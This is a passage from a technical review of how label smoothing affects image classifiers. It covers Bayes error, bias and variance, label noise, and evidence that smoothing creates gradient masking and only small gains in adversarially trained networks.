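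Limited capacity can have the same effect. Suppose the true log-odds between two classes are linear in some feature, so a linear classifier can fit them exactly. Smoothing with $\alpha=0.1$ keeps the average target between 0.05 and 0.95, which limits its log-odds to about ±2.9. The target log-odds now flatten at both ends, so no linear classifier can fit them exactly. Easy examples far from the boundary influence the fit, and if more of them lie on one side, they can move the boundary.

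Small failures of this kind matter more under adversarial attack, because an attack succeeds if it finds one misclassified point within its perturbation budget. If smoothing left the decision unchanged at every possible input, robust accuracy would not change either. But a tiny region of wrong decisions may make every image within that budget of it vulnerable, even if the region contains almost no test images and so hardly affects standard accuracy.

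### Where smoothing distorts the Bayes error most

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. At an input $x$ it is $R(x)=1-\max_k \eta_k$, the chance that even the most probable class is wrong. Li and colleagues calculated how far smoothing moves this quantity. When the best decision is unchanged, the shift at $x$ is

$$s\,\Big|\,1-\frac{K}{K-1}R(x)\Big|,$$

and the total weights each shift by how common such inputs are. Using the four-class example again, the Bayes error moves by 0.07 on the clear image and by 0.035 on the ambiguous one. The distortion is largest in common, easily classified regions and smallest where classes overlap.

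This order reverses the one in the table because the calculation uses the average target over many labels. That average mixes the true class distribution with a uniform one, which is far from the truth on the clear image, where one class is nearly certain, and closer to it on the ambiguous image. The table describes a network that fits one target for one image, and such a network is much too confident when the image is ambiguous. Both calculations still favour more smoothing where classes overlap.

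Structural label smoothing, which Li and colleagues built on this result, groups the training data into clusters and estimates a bound on the Bayes error in each. It does this by connecting the points in the shortest possible tree and counting the links between points of different classes. It then gives more smoothing to clusters with a higher estimated error, while keeping the average strength fixed. Each target still divides the smoothing equally among the wrong classes, so the method can reduce the error in how much smoothing is applied but not the error in how it is divided.

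On the synthetic data, with an average strength of 0.3, structural smoothing reduced the test error from 25.7% to between 24.6% and 25.0%, depending on how much the strength varied between clusters. When Li and colleagues reversed the allocation and smoothed the easy clusters most, the error was between 25.4% and 26.0%. This is good evidence that it mattered which clusters were smoothed most on this data. The gains on real images were less clear. For a MobileNet on CIFAR-100 with batch normalisation and a strength of 0.2, the error fell from 37.8% to 37.2%, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points.

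Li and colleagues also measured the share of training images in each cluster that had an adversarial example nearby, using networks trained without regularisation. The correlation between this share and the estimated Bayes error was 0.77 on SVHN (a set of house-number digits), 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on CIFAR-100. Small perturbations therefore tend to succeed in regions where classes overlap.

### When smoothing pays despite its bias

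A biased target can still be better than an unbiased one if it is less noisy. Let $\ell_k=-\ln p_k$ be the loss for a given prediction if the label is $k$. Training should use the average of these losses weighted by the true class probabilities $\eta_k$, which is $\sum_k\eta_k\ell_k$. A one-hot target replaces this average with the loss for the one label that was drawn, which is correct on average but has variance $V$. Smoothing multiplies the variance by $(1-\alpha)^2$, a 19% reduction at $\alpha=0.1$. It also adds a bias of $\alpha B$, where $B$ is the unweighted average of the losses over all classes minus the weighted average.

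With $n$ similar images, the mean squared error of the estimated loss is $\alpha^2B^2+(1-\alpha)^2V/n$. It is lowest at

$$\alpha^*=\frac{V/n}{B^2+V/n}.$$

Some smoothing therefore helps whenever labels are uncertain, but the best amount falls towards zero as data accumulate, because averaging removes variance but not bias. Mixing in a distribution closer to the truth reduces $B$ and allows a larger $\alpha$. If that distribution is $\eta$ itself, the bias disappears and the best $\alpha$ is 1. The formula explains the trade-off, but it doesn't give a value of $\alpha$ to use in training because it describes the loss of a fixed prediction, not the accuracy of a trained network.

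*A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon et al., 2021) makes the general version of this argument. A teacher that provides the true class probabilities lowers the variance of the student's objective, while one that only approximates them trades bias against variance. A good teacher therefore needs good probability estimates, but it need not be the most accurate classifier. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) similarly bounds the student's error by the mean squared error between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones. Uniform smoothing amounts to a very poor teacher, because its targets depend on the label and nothing else about the image. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) adds that the balance between bias and variance differs between examples and shifts during training, with bias dominating at the start and variance becoming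 important later.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, measured bias and variance on CIFAR-10 by training a network five times at each of nine smoothing factors. More smoothing typically lowered variance and raised bias. They defined bias as the distance from the average prediction to the one-hot label. Smoothing trains the network's predictions away from that label, so some of the increase in bias follows from the definition.

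Wei and colleagues find that the best smoothing factor falls as label noise increases and eventually becomes negative, which puts the target above 1 for the labelled class and below 0 for the others. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that noisier labels require more smoothing. When Wei and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the labels in AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, accuracy was 79.8% with $\alpha=0.4$, 82.4% with one-hot targets and 86.4% with $\alpha=-1.14$.

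The two analyses make different assumptions about the network. Chen and colleagues assume that it fits even the wrong labels, so softer targets limit the damage. Wei and colleagues consider the expected loss over the noisy labels, where the noise has already smoothed the average target and more smoothing takes it further from the truth. Chen and colleagues also minimise test loss, whereas the AG News figures are accuracies.

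Wei and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise fit this reading. When they trained a ResNet-34 from scratch, accuracy was 54.8% at $\alpha=0.8$ but only 40.3% at $\alpha=-0.4$. When they first trained with one-hot targets and then continued at a very low learning rate, accuracy was higher at $\alpha=-0.4$ (57.0%) than at $\alpha=0.8$ (51.3%). Their explanation, that negative smoothing makes a network overconfident too early in training, is compatible with this reading.

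### Random wrong labels and memorisation

Li and colleagues point out that the smoothed target is the average target produced by randomly changing labels, where each label is kept with probability $1-s$ and otherwise replaced with one of the other classes chosen at random. If the training code draws new labels on every pass through the data, the network trains on something close to that average. If it draws them once before training, the equivalence lasts only until the network memorises them.

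With $\alpha=0.1$ on CIFAR-10, the corresponding noise would give about 4,500 of the 50,000 training images a wrong label. A network that memorises these labels learns to misclassify those images with high confidence, whereas one trained to memorise smoothed targets learns a probability of 0.91 for the original label on every image.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, prove that memorising wrong labels can make a classifier vulnerable to attack. Each memorised wrong label creates a point where the classifier is wrong, and any image within the perturbation budget of that point is vulnerable. With enough training data, such points lie close to a large share of all inputs. Any classifier that fits all the noisy labels then has an adversarial risk of at least 25%, the share of inputs on which an attack within the budget succeeds. This holds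 for every model and training method, as long as the inputs lie in a bounded region.

However, a rough calculation for MNIST, with perturbations of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, puts "enough" at about $10^{784}$ images, whereas the effect appears in experiments with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that, without further assumptions, some classifiers can fit noisy labels and remain robust even when the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. They therefore suspect that the way neural networks fit isolated points makes the vulnerable regions much larger than they need to be.

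Paleka and Sanyal compared uniform label noise with labels corrupted by a worst-case adversary. Uniform noise produces at least half as much risk as the adversary's choices if the perturbation budget is doubled and the dataset is larger by a logarithmic factor. They also trained ResNet-34 networks until the networks fitted three versions of CIFAR-10: the original labels, labels from human annotators with about 9% errors, and labels with the same rate of uniform noise. Under a PGD attack, the network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, while the one trained on uniform noise was clearly worse. Human errors were also less harmful than uniform noise on CIFAR-100, where the error rate was about 40%.

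Human errors differ from uniform noise in two ways. Annotators confuse similar classes, and they also make their mistakes on unusual images. This result therefore does not prove that dividing probability uniformly among the wrong classes harms robustness. Paleka and Sanyal's explanation relies on the second difference. Memorising an error on an unusual image exposes few other inputs to attack, and the images that annotators mislabelled did have higher memorisation scores, which measure how atypical an image is. Their supporting proof uses only two classes, so there is only one wrong class and the wrong-class probability cannot be divided.

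The 9% noise rate matches label smoothing with ten classes and $\alpha=0.1$, so the network trained with uniform noise had the same expected targets as an ordinary smoothed network. Its weakness came from memorising individual wrong labels, and smoothing does not create such labels. Adversarial training may also avoid some of that weakness, since it did not memorise label noise in experiments by Zhu and colleagues that Paleka and Sanyal cite.

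## Can label smoothing make a model look more robust than it is?

In 2019, two groups reported that label smoothing could make a network about as robust as adversarial training does, with almost no extra computation. Stronger attacks later showed that smoothed networks of this kind had little real robustness.

### The early claims

Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, compared four ways of giving a smoothing strength $s$ to the wrong classes. If wrong class $k$ gets a share $w_k$ of that total, the loss is the one-hot loss plus

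$$s\,\Big(z_y-\sum_{k\neq y} w_k z_k\Big),$$

so the shares determine which margins the penalty shrinks. Uniform smoothing shrinks them all equally. "Adversarial" smoothing gives the whole amount to the class with the lowest logit, because that target produces the highest loss. "Boltzmann" smoothing is a softer version that spreads the amount but favours low logits, and "second-best" smoothing gives it all to the most probable wrong class.

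They tested the networks with four attacks. FGSM takes a single gradient step as large as the perturbation budget allows, and BIM takes several smaller ones. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. All four kinds of smoothing generally did better than one-hot training and differed only slightly from each other. For example, under FGSM with a budget of about 13 pixel levels, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing strength of 0.4 kept 38.9% accuracy with uniform smoothing and 45.0% with Boltzmann smoothing.

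Goibert and Dohmatob called their methods competitive with adversarial training, but they conceded in a footnote that more iterations of C&W would have broken this ResNet and one of their other networks. We can't tell from such weak attacks whether the way probability is divided among the wrong classes affects real robustness.

Their best evidence for a real gain comes from linear classifiers, where a formula gives the strongest perturbation exactly, so the result doesn't depend on an attack finding it. On a synthetic two-class problem, a classifier trained with adversarial smoothing was more robust than the one with the best standard accuracy. The more accurate classifier weighted all features equally, including weak ones that a small perturbation could reverse, while the smoothed one relied more on the strong features.

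Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, asked whether such regularisers could replace adversarial training. They started from an estimate of the smallest perturbation that moves an image from class $y$ to class $i$, which assumes that the logits change linearly:

$$\varepsilon_i \approx \frac{z_y-z_i}{\lVert\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_i\rVert_1}$$

Adversarial training lowers both the margin in the numerator and the gradient difference in the denominator, but it lowers the gradient difference much more. Label smoothing lowers the margin directly, and Shafahi and colleagues hoped it would lower the gradient difference too. Smoothing alone left MNIST networks with 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD, whether $\alpha$ was 0.2, 0.75 or 0.95. When Shafahi and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the training images, the gradient difference fell sharply and measured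 robustness rose.

They tested FGSM and PGD attacks, each with the cross-entropy loss and with a margin loss, and attacks transferred from other networks. On CIFAR-10, a label-smoothed network with $\alpha=0.95$ and strong noise kept 53.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. With the margin loss, the smoothed network kept 40.7% and the adversarially trained one kept 46.9%.

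Shafahi and colleagues ran longer attacks on a related network trained with noise and "logit squeezing", which penalises large logits. Its accuracy was 52.3% under 20-step PGD, 49.9% with nine random restarts and 40.9% with 1,000 steps. They acknowledged that this network was less robust to strong attacks than the adversarially trained one, but noted that it had higher standard accuracy and trained faster. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Trost (2019), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, concluded that logit squeezing only makes the attack's optimisation harder. Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*, similarly found that noise with label smoothing does not make a network more robust.

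### One smoothed network under many attacks

Fu and colleagues ran the clearest test. They trained a WideResNet-34-10, a large image network, on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing ($\alpha=0.9$) but no noise or adversarial examples, and compared it with an adversarially trained network of the same design. All the attacks below have a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Smoothed network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
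|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01 | 52.32 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83 | 51.24 |
| PGD, 20 steps, margin loss | 74.10 | 50.73 |
| MultiTargeted | 25.02 | 50.34 |
| APGD-CE | 6.86 | 49.35 |
| Output-diversified starts | 0.15 | 49.13 |

The same design trained with one-hot targets had 0% accuracy under PGD, so 74.83% looks like a large gain. The last three attacks remove most or all of that gain, while the adversarially trained network loses only about two points. The MultiTargeted attack restarts 18 times, each time aiming to raise the score of a different wrong class. APGD-CE, the cross-entropy component of AutoAttack, begins with large steps. The last attack restarts 20 times from points chosen to change the logits in different ways.

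Even the results under weaker attacks suggest that the smoothed network may look more robust than it is. A longer attack should do at least as much harm as a shorter one, but the smoothed network was more accurate after 20 steps of PGD than after 10. Fu and colleagues used smaller steps when they used more of them, and they suggest that larger steps help an attack escape from a bad direction. They had also chosen $\alpha=0.9$ because it gave the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD, and this way of choosing favours the network against which that attack works worst.

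The starting point also mattered for the C&W attack. In a version that limits the total squared change to the pixels, the smoothed network kept 37.83% accuracy when the search began at the original image and 8.49% when it began at a black one. The adversarially trained network kept 43.14% and 42.12%, respectively.

Perturbations computed on an ordinary network lowered the smoothed network's accuracy more than PGD using the smoothed network's own gradients. The smoothed network's accuracy was 8.15% under transferred PGD and 9.23% under transferred C&W, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy stayed at about 85% under both. Many harmful perturbations of the smoothed network therefore existed within the budget, and PGD on the network itself failed to find them.

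Fu and colleagues still recommend label smoothing where someone needs a low level of defence quickly and with little computation. Their transfer results are a strong argument against this, because an attacker who can train an ordinary network on similar data doesn't need access to the defended one.

Similar claims have since appeared for text. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) reports that smoothing makes BERT-type language models significantly more robust to several popular attacks. Text attacks usually change words or characters rather than pixel values, so the image results do not show whether that gain is real.

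### Why a local search fails

At $\alpha=0.9$ the best margin is only about 0.75, but a small margin does not by itself protect an image. Dividing all the logits by ten would make every margin ten times smaller, but it would not move the decision boundary or change the sign of the margin's gradient, and PGD uses only that sign. Something must also be wrong with the direction of the gradient.

Label smoothing trains the network towards the same margin on every training image, so the logits can become nearly flat around those images. The small slopes that remain may not point towards the nearest boundary, and the margin may still fall steeply farther away. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, similarly argue that smoothing flattens the loss only close to the training data. This would explain why attacks with larger steps and different starting points work so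 well, though Fu and colleagues say they did not find the underlying cause.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains the misleading direction more specifically. The margin loss is $z_{\max}-z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest wrong logit, so its gradient is the sum of a part that raises the wrong logit and a part that lowers the correct one. The paper calls the gradient imbalanced when one part dominates and leads the attack the wrong way. In its one-dimensional example, the input is 0 and may move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct logit quickly but also lowers the wrong one, so the prediction stays correct. Moving left raises both logits, and the wrong one overtakes the correct one. The gradient at 0 points right because the correct logit changes faster there.

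The same pattern appeared in real networks. Against four defences with highly imbalanced gradients, PGD succeeded more often when it only raised the largest wrong logit than when it used the full margin loss. Against standard adversarial training, the full margin loss worked better. In one example, the attack could succeed by moving in a direction that raised the correct logit, which an attack on the margin is normally meant to lower.

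Ma and colleagues name label smoothing as a major cause of imbalanced gradients. Fu and colleagues object that this does not explain how smoothing causes the imbalance. The objection is fair, but the two accounts are compatible. If the logits are nearly flat around an image, small differences between their slopes can determine the attack's direction.

A search on a smoothed network may also need more steps. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) trained small networks on a two-dimensional problem with three classes. They moved a point by gradient steps until the network gave another class more than 95% confidence. The search succeeded both times, after 763 steps with one-hot training and 3,113 with $\alpha=0.05$. The smoothed target gives the labelled class a probability of only about 0.967, so the 95% threshold accounts for some of the delay.

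### When the attack uses the smoothed target

An attack that maximises the smoothed loss can also fail because a step that raises this loss can make a correct prediction more secure.

Suppose there are ten classes and the correct class has the same margin $m$ over every wrong class. The smoothed loss is then

$$\ell(m)=\ln\!\big(1+9e^{-m}\big)+\frac{9\alpha}{10}\,m.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 4.5 and rises on either side. It is 0.509 at a margin of 5, 0.640 at 3 and 0.638 at 7. At 5, the loss increases with the margin, so PGD starting there would increase the margin and move away from a misclassification.

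An attack that found the exact maximum loss would be more reliable at a small $\alpha$, but not at a large one. The table compares the loss of confident, correct predictions with the lowest loss at which a wrong class ties with the correct one.

| α | Best margin | Loss at the best margin | Lowest loss at a tie | Larger equal margin with the same loss as the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 12.0 |
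| 0.9 | 0.75 | 2.27 | 2.28 | 1.2 |

With $\alpha=0.1$, a correct prediction has a higher loss than the lowest-loss tie between the correct class and another class only if its margins exceed 12, but margins above 1.2 are enough with $\alpha=0.9$. Even an attack that maximises the loss perfectly could then select a perturbation that makes the correct prediction more secure over one that barely causes a mistake.

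This inflates measured robustness in an evaluation. In adversarial training, it can do harm because some of the network's updates use perturbations that pose no threat. How often this happens depends on how many margins exceed the best value. At $\alpha=0.1$ the problem may be uncommon, since adversarial training keeps margins small, as Shafahi and colleagues found. Using the one-hot label in the attack avoids the problem entirely, and the outer loss can still use the smoothed target.

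This hazard doesn't explain the high PGD accuracy that Fu and colleagues measured. Their label-smoothed network also kept 74.10% accuracy when PGD used the margin loss, which always rises as the margin shrinks.

### Mask-AT: robustness that comes from a weak attack

Naseer and colleagues deliberately built Mask-AT, a training method that produces false robustness. It adds uniform random noise several times larger than the perturbation budget, takes one FGSM step and clips the result back to the budget. The network then trains on the resulting image with a smoothed target.

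Without label smoothing, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and noise of up to six times that size had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Raising the smoothing strength to 0.75 (an $\alpha$ of about 0.83) increased this to around 75% and left standard accuracy high.

The large noise helps explain why the training perturbations are weak. If the FGSM step is as large as the budget, the step has no effect on a pixel whose noise exceeds 16 levels in either direction, because the pixel ends at the same limit whichever way the step goes. With noise spread evenly between −48 and 48 levels, this happens for two-thirds of the pixels. Most of the training perturbation is then random, which makes Mask-AT similar to the noise and smoothing that Shafahi and colleagues used.

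Naseer and colleagues exposed the false robustness with an attack guided by a second network that has no gradient masking. The attack changes the image so that the defended network's logits move away from those for the clean image and towards those of the second network. It also uses the second network's logits to rescale the defended network's logits in the cross-entropy loss. They tested the attack on WideResNets with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, Mask-AT kept 72.9% accuracy under 100-step PGD but only 29.7% under 50 steps of the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 39.5% to 1.6%.

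Published defences showed the same weakness. Feature scattering creates training perturbations by moving an image's internal features, then trains with smoothed labels. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 42.0% under PGD to 1.1% under the guided attack. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang, 2019) proposed a defence that also combines one-step perturbations, a random start and softened labels. Wang added the random start and aimed the attack at the most confusing wrong class to avoid gradient masking, but Ma and colleagues still found highly imbalanced gradients in this defence.

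Smoothing had a much smaller masking effect when Naseer and colleagues trained with ten attack steps instead of one. A network trained with ordinary multi-step adversarial training and a smoothing strength of 0.5 lost only about two points on CIFAR-10 when they replaced PGD with the guided attack. Strong perturbations during training seem to prevent most of the false robustness, so results from Mask-AT don't necessarily apply to all adversarial training with smoothed labels.

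### Checks that expose the problem

Simple tests can sometimes reveal that a model is less robust than it looks. An attack with many steps should do more harm than one with a single step, and an attack with full access to the network should do more harm than one transferred from another network. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network failed both tests. But Naseer and colleagues note that feature scattering and a related defence generally pass such tests and still lose much of their accuracy to the guided attack. Shafahi and colleagues also confirmed that PGD could reduce their network's accuracy to 0% with an unlimited budget. This shows that the attack can succeed when large enough perturbations are allowed, but not that it finds the harmful perturbations within eight levels.

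Longer attacks and better starting points give stronger evidence of whether a model is robust. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered feature scattering's accuracy on SVHN from 60.6% to 25.7%. Random restarts were much less effective against the logit-squeezed network of Shafahi and colleagues, but starting points chosen to vary the logits almost completely broke Fu and colleagues' network.

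Attacking a model with several losses guards against a misleading gradient from any one of them. Ma and colleagues developed an attack that first changes either the correct logit or the largest wrong logit, alternating between restarts, and then switches to the margin between the two. On six of the 17 defences they tested, all based on adversarial training, this attack lowered accuracy by over two points more than the best other single attack did.

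Gradient-free attacks are an independent check, but they can also fail. Naseer and colleagues ran AutoAttack's four attacks separately on feature scattering, and the most damaging one varied with the dataset.

| Part of AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 64.2 | 44.8 | 24.5 |
| APGD, logit ratios | 48.9 | 3.0 | 20.2 |
| FAB | 40.8 | 8.3 | 15.8 |
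| Square Attack, no gradients | 59.1 | 24.7 | 65.7 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gradient-free attack did more damage than the cross-entropy attack, which had full access to the gradients. This is a clear sign of gradient masking. On SVHN, the gradient-free attack missed most of the harmful perturbations that the other attacks found. The full AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, so its result can't be higher than the lowest figure in each column. APGD with cross-entropy, which reduced Fu and colleagues' smoothed network to 6.86%, would by itself have put feature scattering's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 44.8%.

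## How much does uniform smoothing add to adversarial training?

In experiments that change only the training target, uniform smoothing has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, and in many settings it has produced no measurable gain. None of these experiments used a perturbation budget above 8/255.

### Half a point on CIFAR-10

Pang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 against PGD with a budget of 8/255, apparently using one-hot labels in the attack and smoothed targets only in the outer loss. From each run they kept the checkpoint that did best under ten-step PGD. Their gains are therefore in peak robustness, so someone who already stops training early would still benefit.

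The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The 1,000-step PGD attacks restart ten times, and the C&W loss is a margin loss.

| α | ResNet-18, PGD with cross-entropy | ResNet-18, PGD with C&W loss | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.31 | 50.55 | 48.51 | 52.19 |
| 0.1 | 52.85 | 50.59 | 48.76 | 52.74 |
| 0.2 | 52.92 | 50.90 | 49.20 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 53.02 | 50.85 | 49.24 | 52.70 |
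| 0.4 | 52.96 | 50.44 | 48.83 | 52.71 |

Smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.25 to 0.81 points across all values of α tested, and standard accuracy hardly changed. The size of the gain depends on the attack, though. At α = 0.4, the smoothed ResNet-18 was 0.65 points more accurate than the one-hot network under PGD with cross-entropy, but 0.11 points less accurate under PGD with the C&W loss. Testing only with cross-entropy would therefore have overstated the benefit of heavy smoothing.

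These networks show no sign of the severe gradient masking seen in smoothed networks trained without adversarial examples. Increasing the number of attack restarts from one to ten lowered accuracy by at most 0.18 points at any α. Pang and colleagues also ran two attacks that don't need access to the network's gradients. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs, left the ResNet-18 with about 62% accuracy, and RayS, which searches for perturbations without using gradients, left it with about 53.5%. Both were weaker than AutoAttack, as expected if the network's own gradients are useful for finding adversarial perturbations.

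Pang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps by calibrating confidence, since adversarially trained networks classify only 80% to 85% of clean images correctly. With ten classes, α = 0.2 gives the labelled class a probability of 0.82, close to the ResNet-18's standard accuracy of 82.5%. But the network trains on perturbed images, and it classifies only about half of the perturbed test images correctly. Matching that accuracy would take an α of about 0.55, and the ResNet-18 did best at an α below 0.4. Calibration may therefore explain why some smoothing helps, but it doesn't explain why the best amount is so small.

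The gain also shrank when Pang and colleagues combined label smoothing with other improvements. They replaced ReLU, the usual activation function, with a smooth one called Softplus. Label smoothing then raised the WideResNet-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.31 points at α = 0.1 and 0.21 at α = 0.2. For a network twice as wide, it raised accuracy by 0.02 points at α = 0.1 and lowered it by 0.25 at α = 0.2.

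They also tried α = 0.1 in two faster forms of adversarial training, again with the WideResNet-34-10 and perturbations of up to 8/255. FastAT, which computes each training perturbation in one gradient step, gained 0.44 points under AutoAttack. FreeAT, which reuses gradient computations to save time, gained 0.25. Mask-AT also combined a one-step attack with smoothing, and it produced false robustness. The FastAT result is mildly reassuring because its gain under AutoAttack was larger than its gain of 0.28 points under ten-step PGD.

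### How much identical runs differ

Networks trained identically except for the random seed differ a little in robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues don't report this spread for their smoothing results, but they did train an unsmoothed WideResNet-34-10 five times with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy on clean images and stability under attack. The standard deviation under AutoAttack was 0.10 points at a budget of 8/255 and 0.24 at 0.031. These budgets are almost the same, so five runs evidently give only a rough estimate of the spread.

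Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 ten times with ordinary adversarial training and found a standard deviation of 0.23 (*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, 2020).

If the true figure is 0.24, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.34, so gaps of up to 0.7 points can easily arise by chance. Most of the AutoAttack gains in the table are smaller than that.

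The eight gains are more convincing together, since all are positive. But they aren't independent, because the four for each network are measured against the same unsmoothed run. If that run was unlucky, all four gains would look larger than they are. Allowing for this, the average gain over both networks is 0.55 points, with a standard error of about 0.19. A small real gain therefore seems likely in this set-up, although the standard error is based on the spread from other training runs.

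### Labelled and pseudo-labelled images

Gowal and colleagues used the same dataset and budget but found no clear benefit from smoothing. During training, they ran ten-step PGD against the one-hot label and used the smoothed target only in the outer loss. They tested the networks with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and then with the MultiTargeted attack, and they used separate validation images to choose when to stop training.

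Gowal and colleagues also trained with 500,000 extra images from a larger collection. These had no CIFAR-10 labels, so a classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images supplied "pseudo-labels". They drew half of each training batch from CIFAR-10 and half from the extra images, and smoothed the targets of one half at a time.

| α | CIFAR-10 only (%) | Extra images, smoothing on CIFAR-10 labels (%) | Extra images, smoothing on pseudo-labels (%) |
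|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.80 | 58.41 | 58.41 |
| 0.01 | 50.65 | 58.86 | 57.97 |
| 0.02 | 51.13 | 58.46 | 57.98 |
| 0.05 | 50.91 | 58.34 | 57.65 |
| 0.1 | 50.26 | 58.66 | 57.72 |
| 0.2 | 51.25 | 58.89 | 58.10 |

On CIFAR-10 alone, accuracy fell by 0.54 points at α = 0.1 and rose by 0.45 at α = 0.2. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would cause this reversal, and random variation is the simpler explanation. The five smoothed settings averaged 0.04 points above the baseline. With the extra images, smoothing the CIFAR-10 labels raised accuracy by 0.23 points on average.

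Even these averages may make smoothing look slightly better than it is. The baselines are means over ten runs, but for each smoothed setting Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and reported the one that did better on the validation images.

A true gain of about 0.2 points would be compatible with both their results and those of Pang and colleagues, given the variation between runs. Gowal and colleagues got larger gains from other changes. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 1.5 points, and switching to TRADES raised it by 1.1.

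Smoothing the pseudo-labels looks harmful. Accuracy was lower at all five values of α, by 0.53 points on average, about twice the standard deviation between runs. However, the drop in accuracy did not grow steadily with α and was smallest at α = 0.2.

Gowal and colleagues had expected smoothing to help, because the classifier mislabels some images and smoothing should limit the damage from wrong labels. But a classifier tends to confuse similar classes, so a uniform target may describe its mistakes poorly. That could explain why smoothing failed to help, but not why it did worse than a one-hot target, which makes no allowance for mistakes.

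A network with more data may need less regularisation, but this explanation is also incomplete, because smoothing the CIFAR-10 labels did no harm in the same large-data setting.

### Four datasets and two training methods

Lee and colleagues compared uniform smoothing with one-hot targets on more datasets and at smaller budgets. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with either PGD or TRADES. Smoothing plays a different part in each. The TRADES loss is

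$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,q\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,f_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The left-hand term compares the prediction on the clean image with the target $q$. The right-hand term penalises any change in the prediction under attack and doesn't involve the target at all. Smoothing therefore changes what a TRADES network learns about clean images but has no direct effect on the attack. In PGD training, by contrast, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues give for softened labels uses the same target in the attack and the outer loss.

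Their main test is the adaptive auto attack, or A³, which adapts its random starting points and discards some images during the search to save time. The table compares one-hot and smoothed training under A³. Accuracies are in per cent and changes are in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | PGD, one-hot | PGD, smoothed | Change | TRADES, one-hot | TRADES, smoothed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
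| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.80 | 51.99 | +0.19 | 54.08 | 54.02 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 27.36 | 27.67 | +0.31 | 28.05 | 27.83 | −0.22 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 35.20 | 38.44 | +3.24 | 47.46 | 46.37 | −1.09 |
| STL-10, 8/255 | 33.12 | 32.05 | −1.07 | 33.16 | 33.99 | +0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 71.96 | 71.55 | −0.41 | 73.50 | 73.67 | +0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.04 | 83.13 | +0.09 | 84.29 | 83.96 | −0.33 |

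Lee and colleagues conclude that smoothing brought "no improvements in the robustness performance". This is right in the sense that smoothing had no consistent effect. It raised accuracy in six comparisons and lowered it in six, and the median change is almost zero. In every row, it helped one training method and hurt the other, and neither method benefited on all the datasets.

It is too strong as a statement about each dataset separately. The gain of 3.24 points on SVHN with PGD training is far larger than the variation between runs that Gowal and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The changes on STL-10 deserve less weight because the dataset has only 5,000 training images, so results may vary more from run to run, and a change of one point corresponds to 80 of its 8,000 test images. Lee and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for any of these comparisons.

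The experiment also may not show uniform smoothing at its best, because Lee and colleagues did not tune its strength separately. They used it as a baseline for their own method, which smooths difficult examples more, and matched its strength to that method's average. The strength was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.2 on STL-10. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.1 for PGD and 0.3 for TRADES.

Each network also trained with smoothed targets for only the last 20 of its 110 passes, after 90 with one-hot targets. Those 20 passes include both cuts in the learning rate, at passes 100 and 105, so the smoothed targets were in place when robust overfitting usually sets in. The late start probably doesn't explain the lack of a gain. When Lee and colleagues applied their own method from the beginning of training, with the same difficulty scores, A³ accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower than with the late start by 0.34 points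 for PGD and 0.14 for TRADES. This is the closest available check, though uniform smoothing might behave differently.

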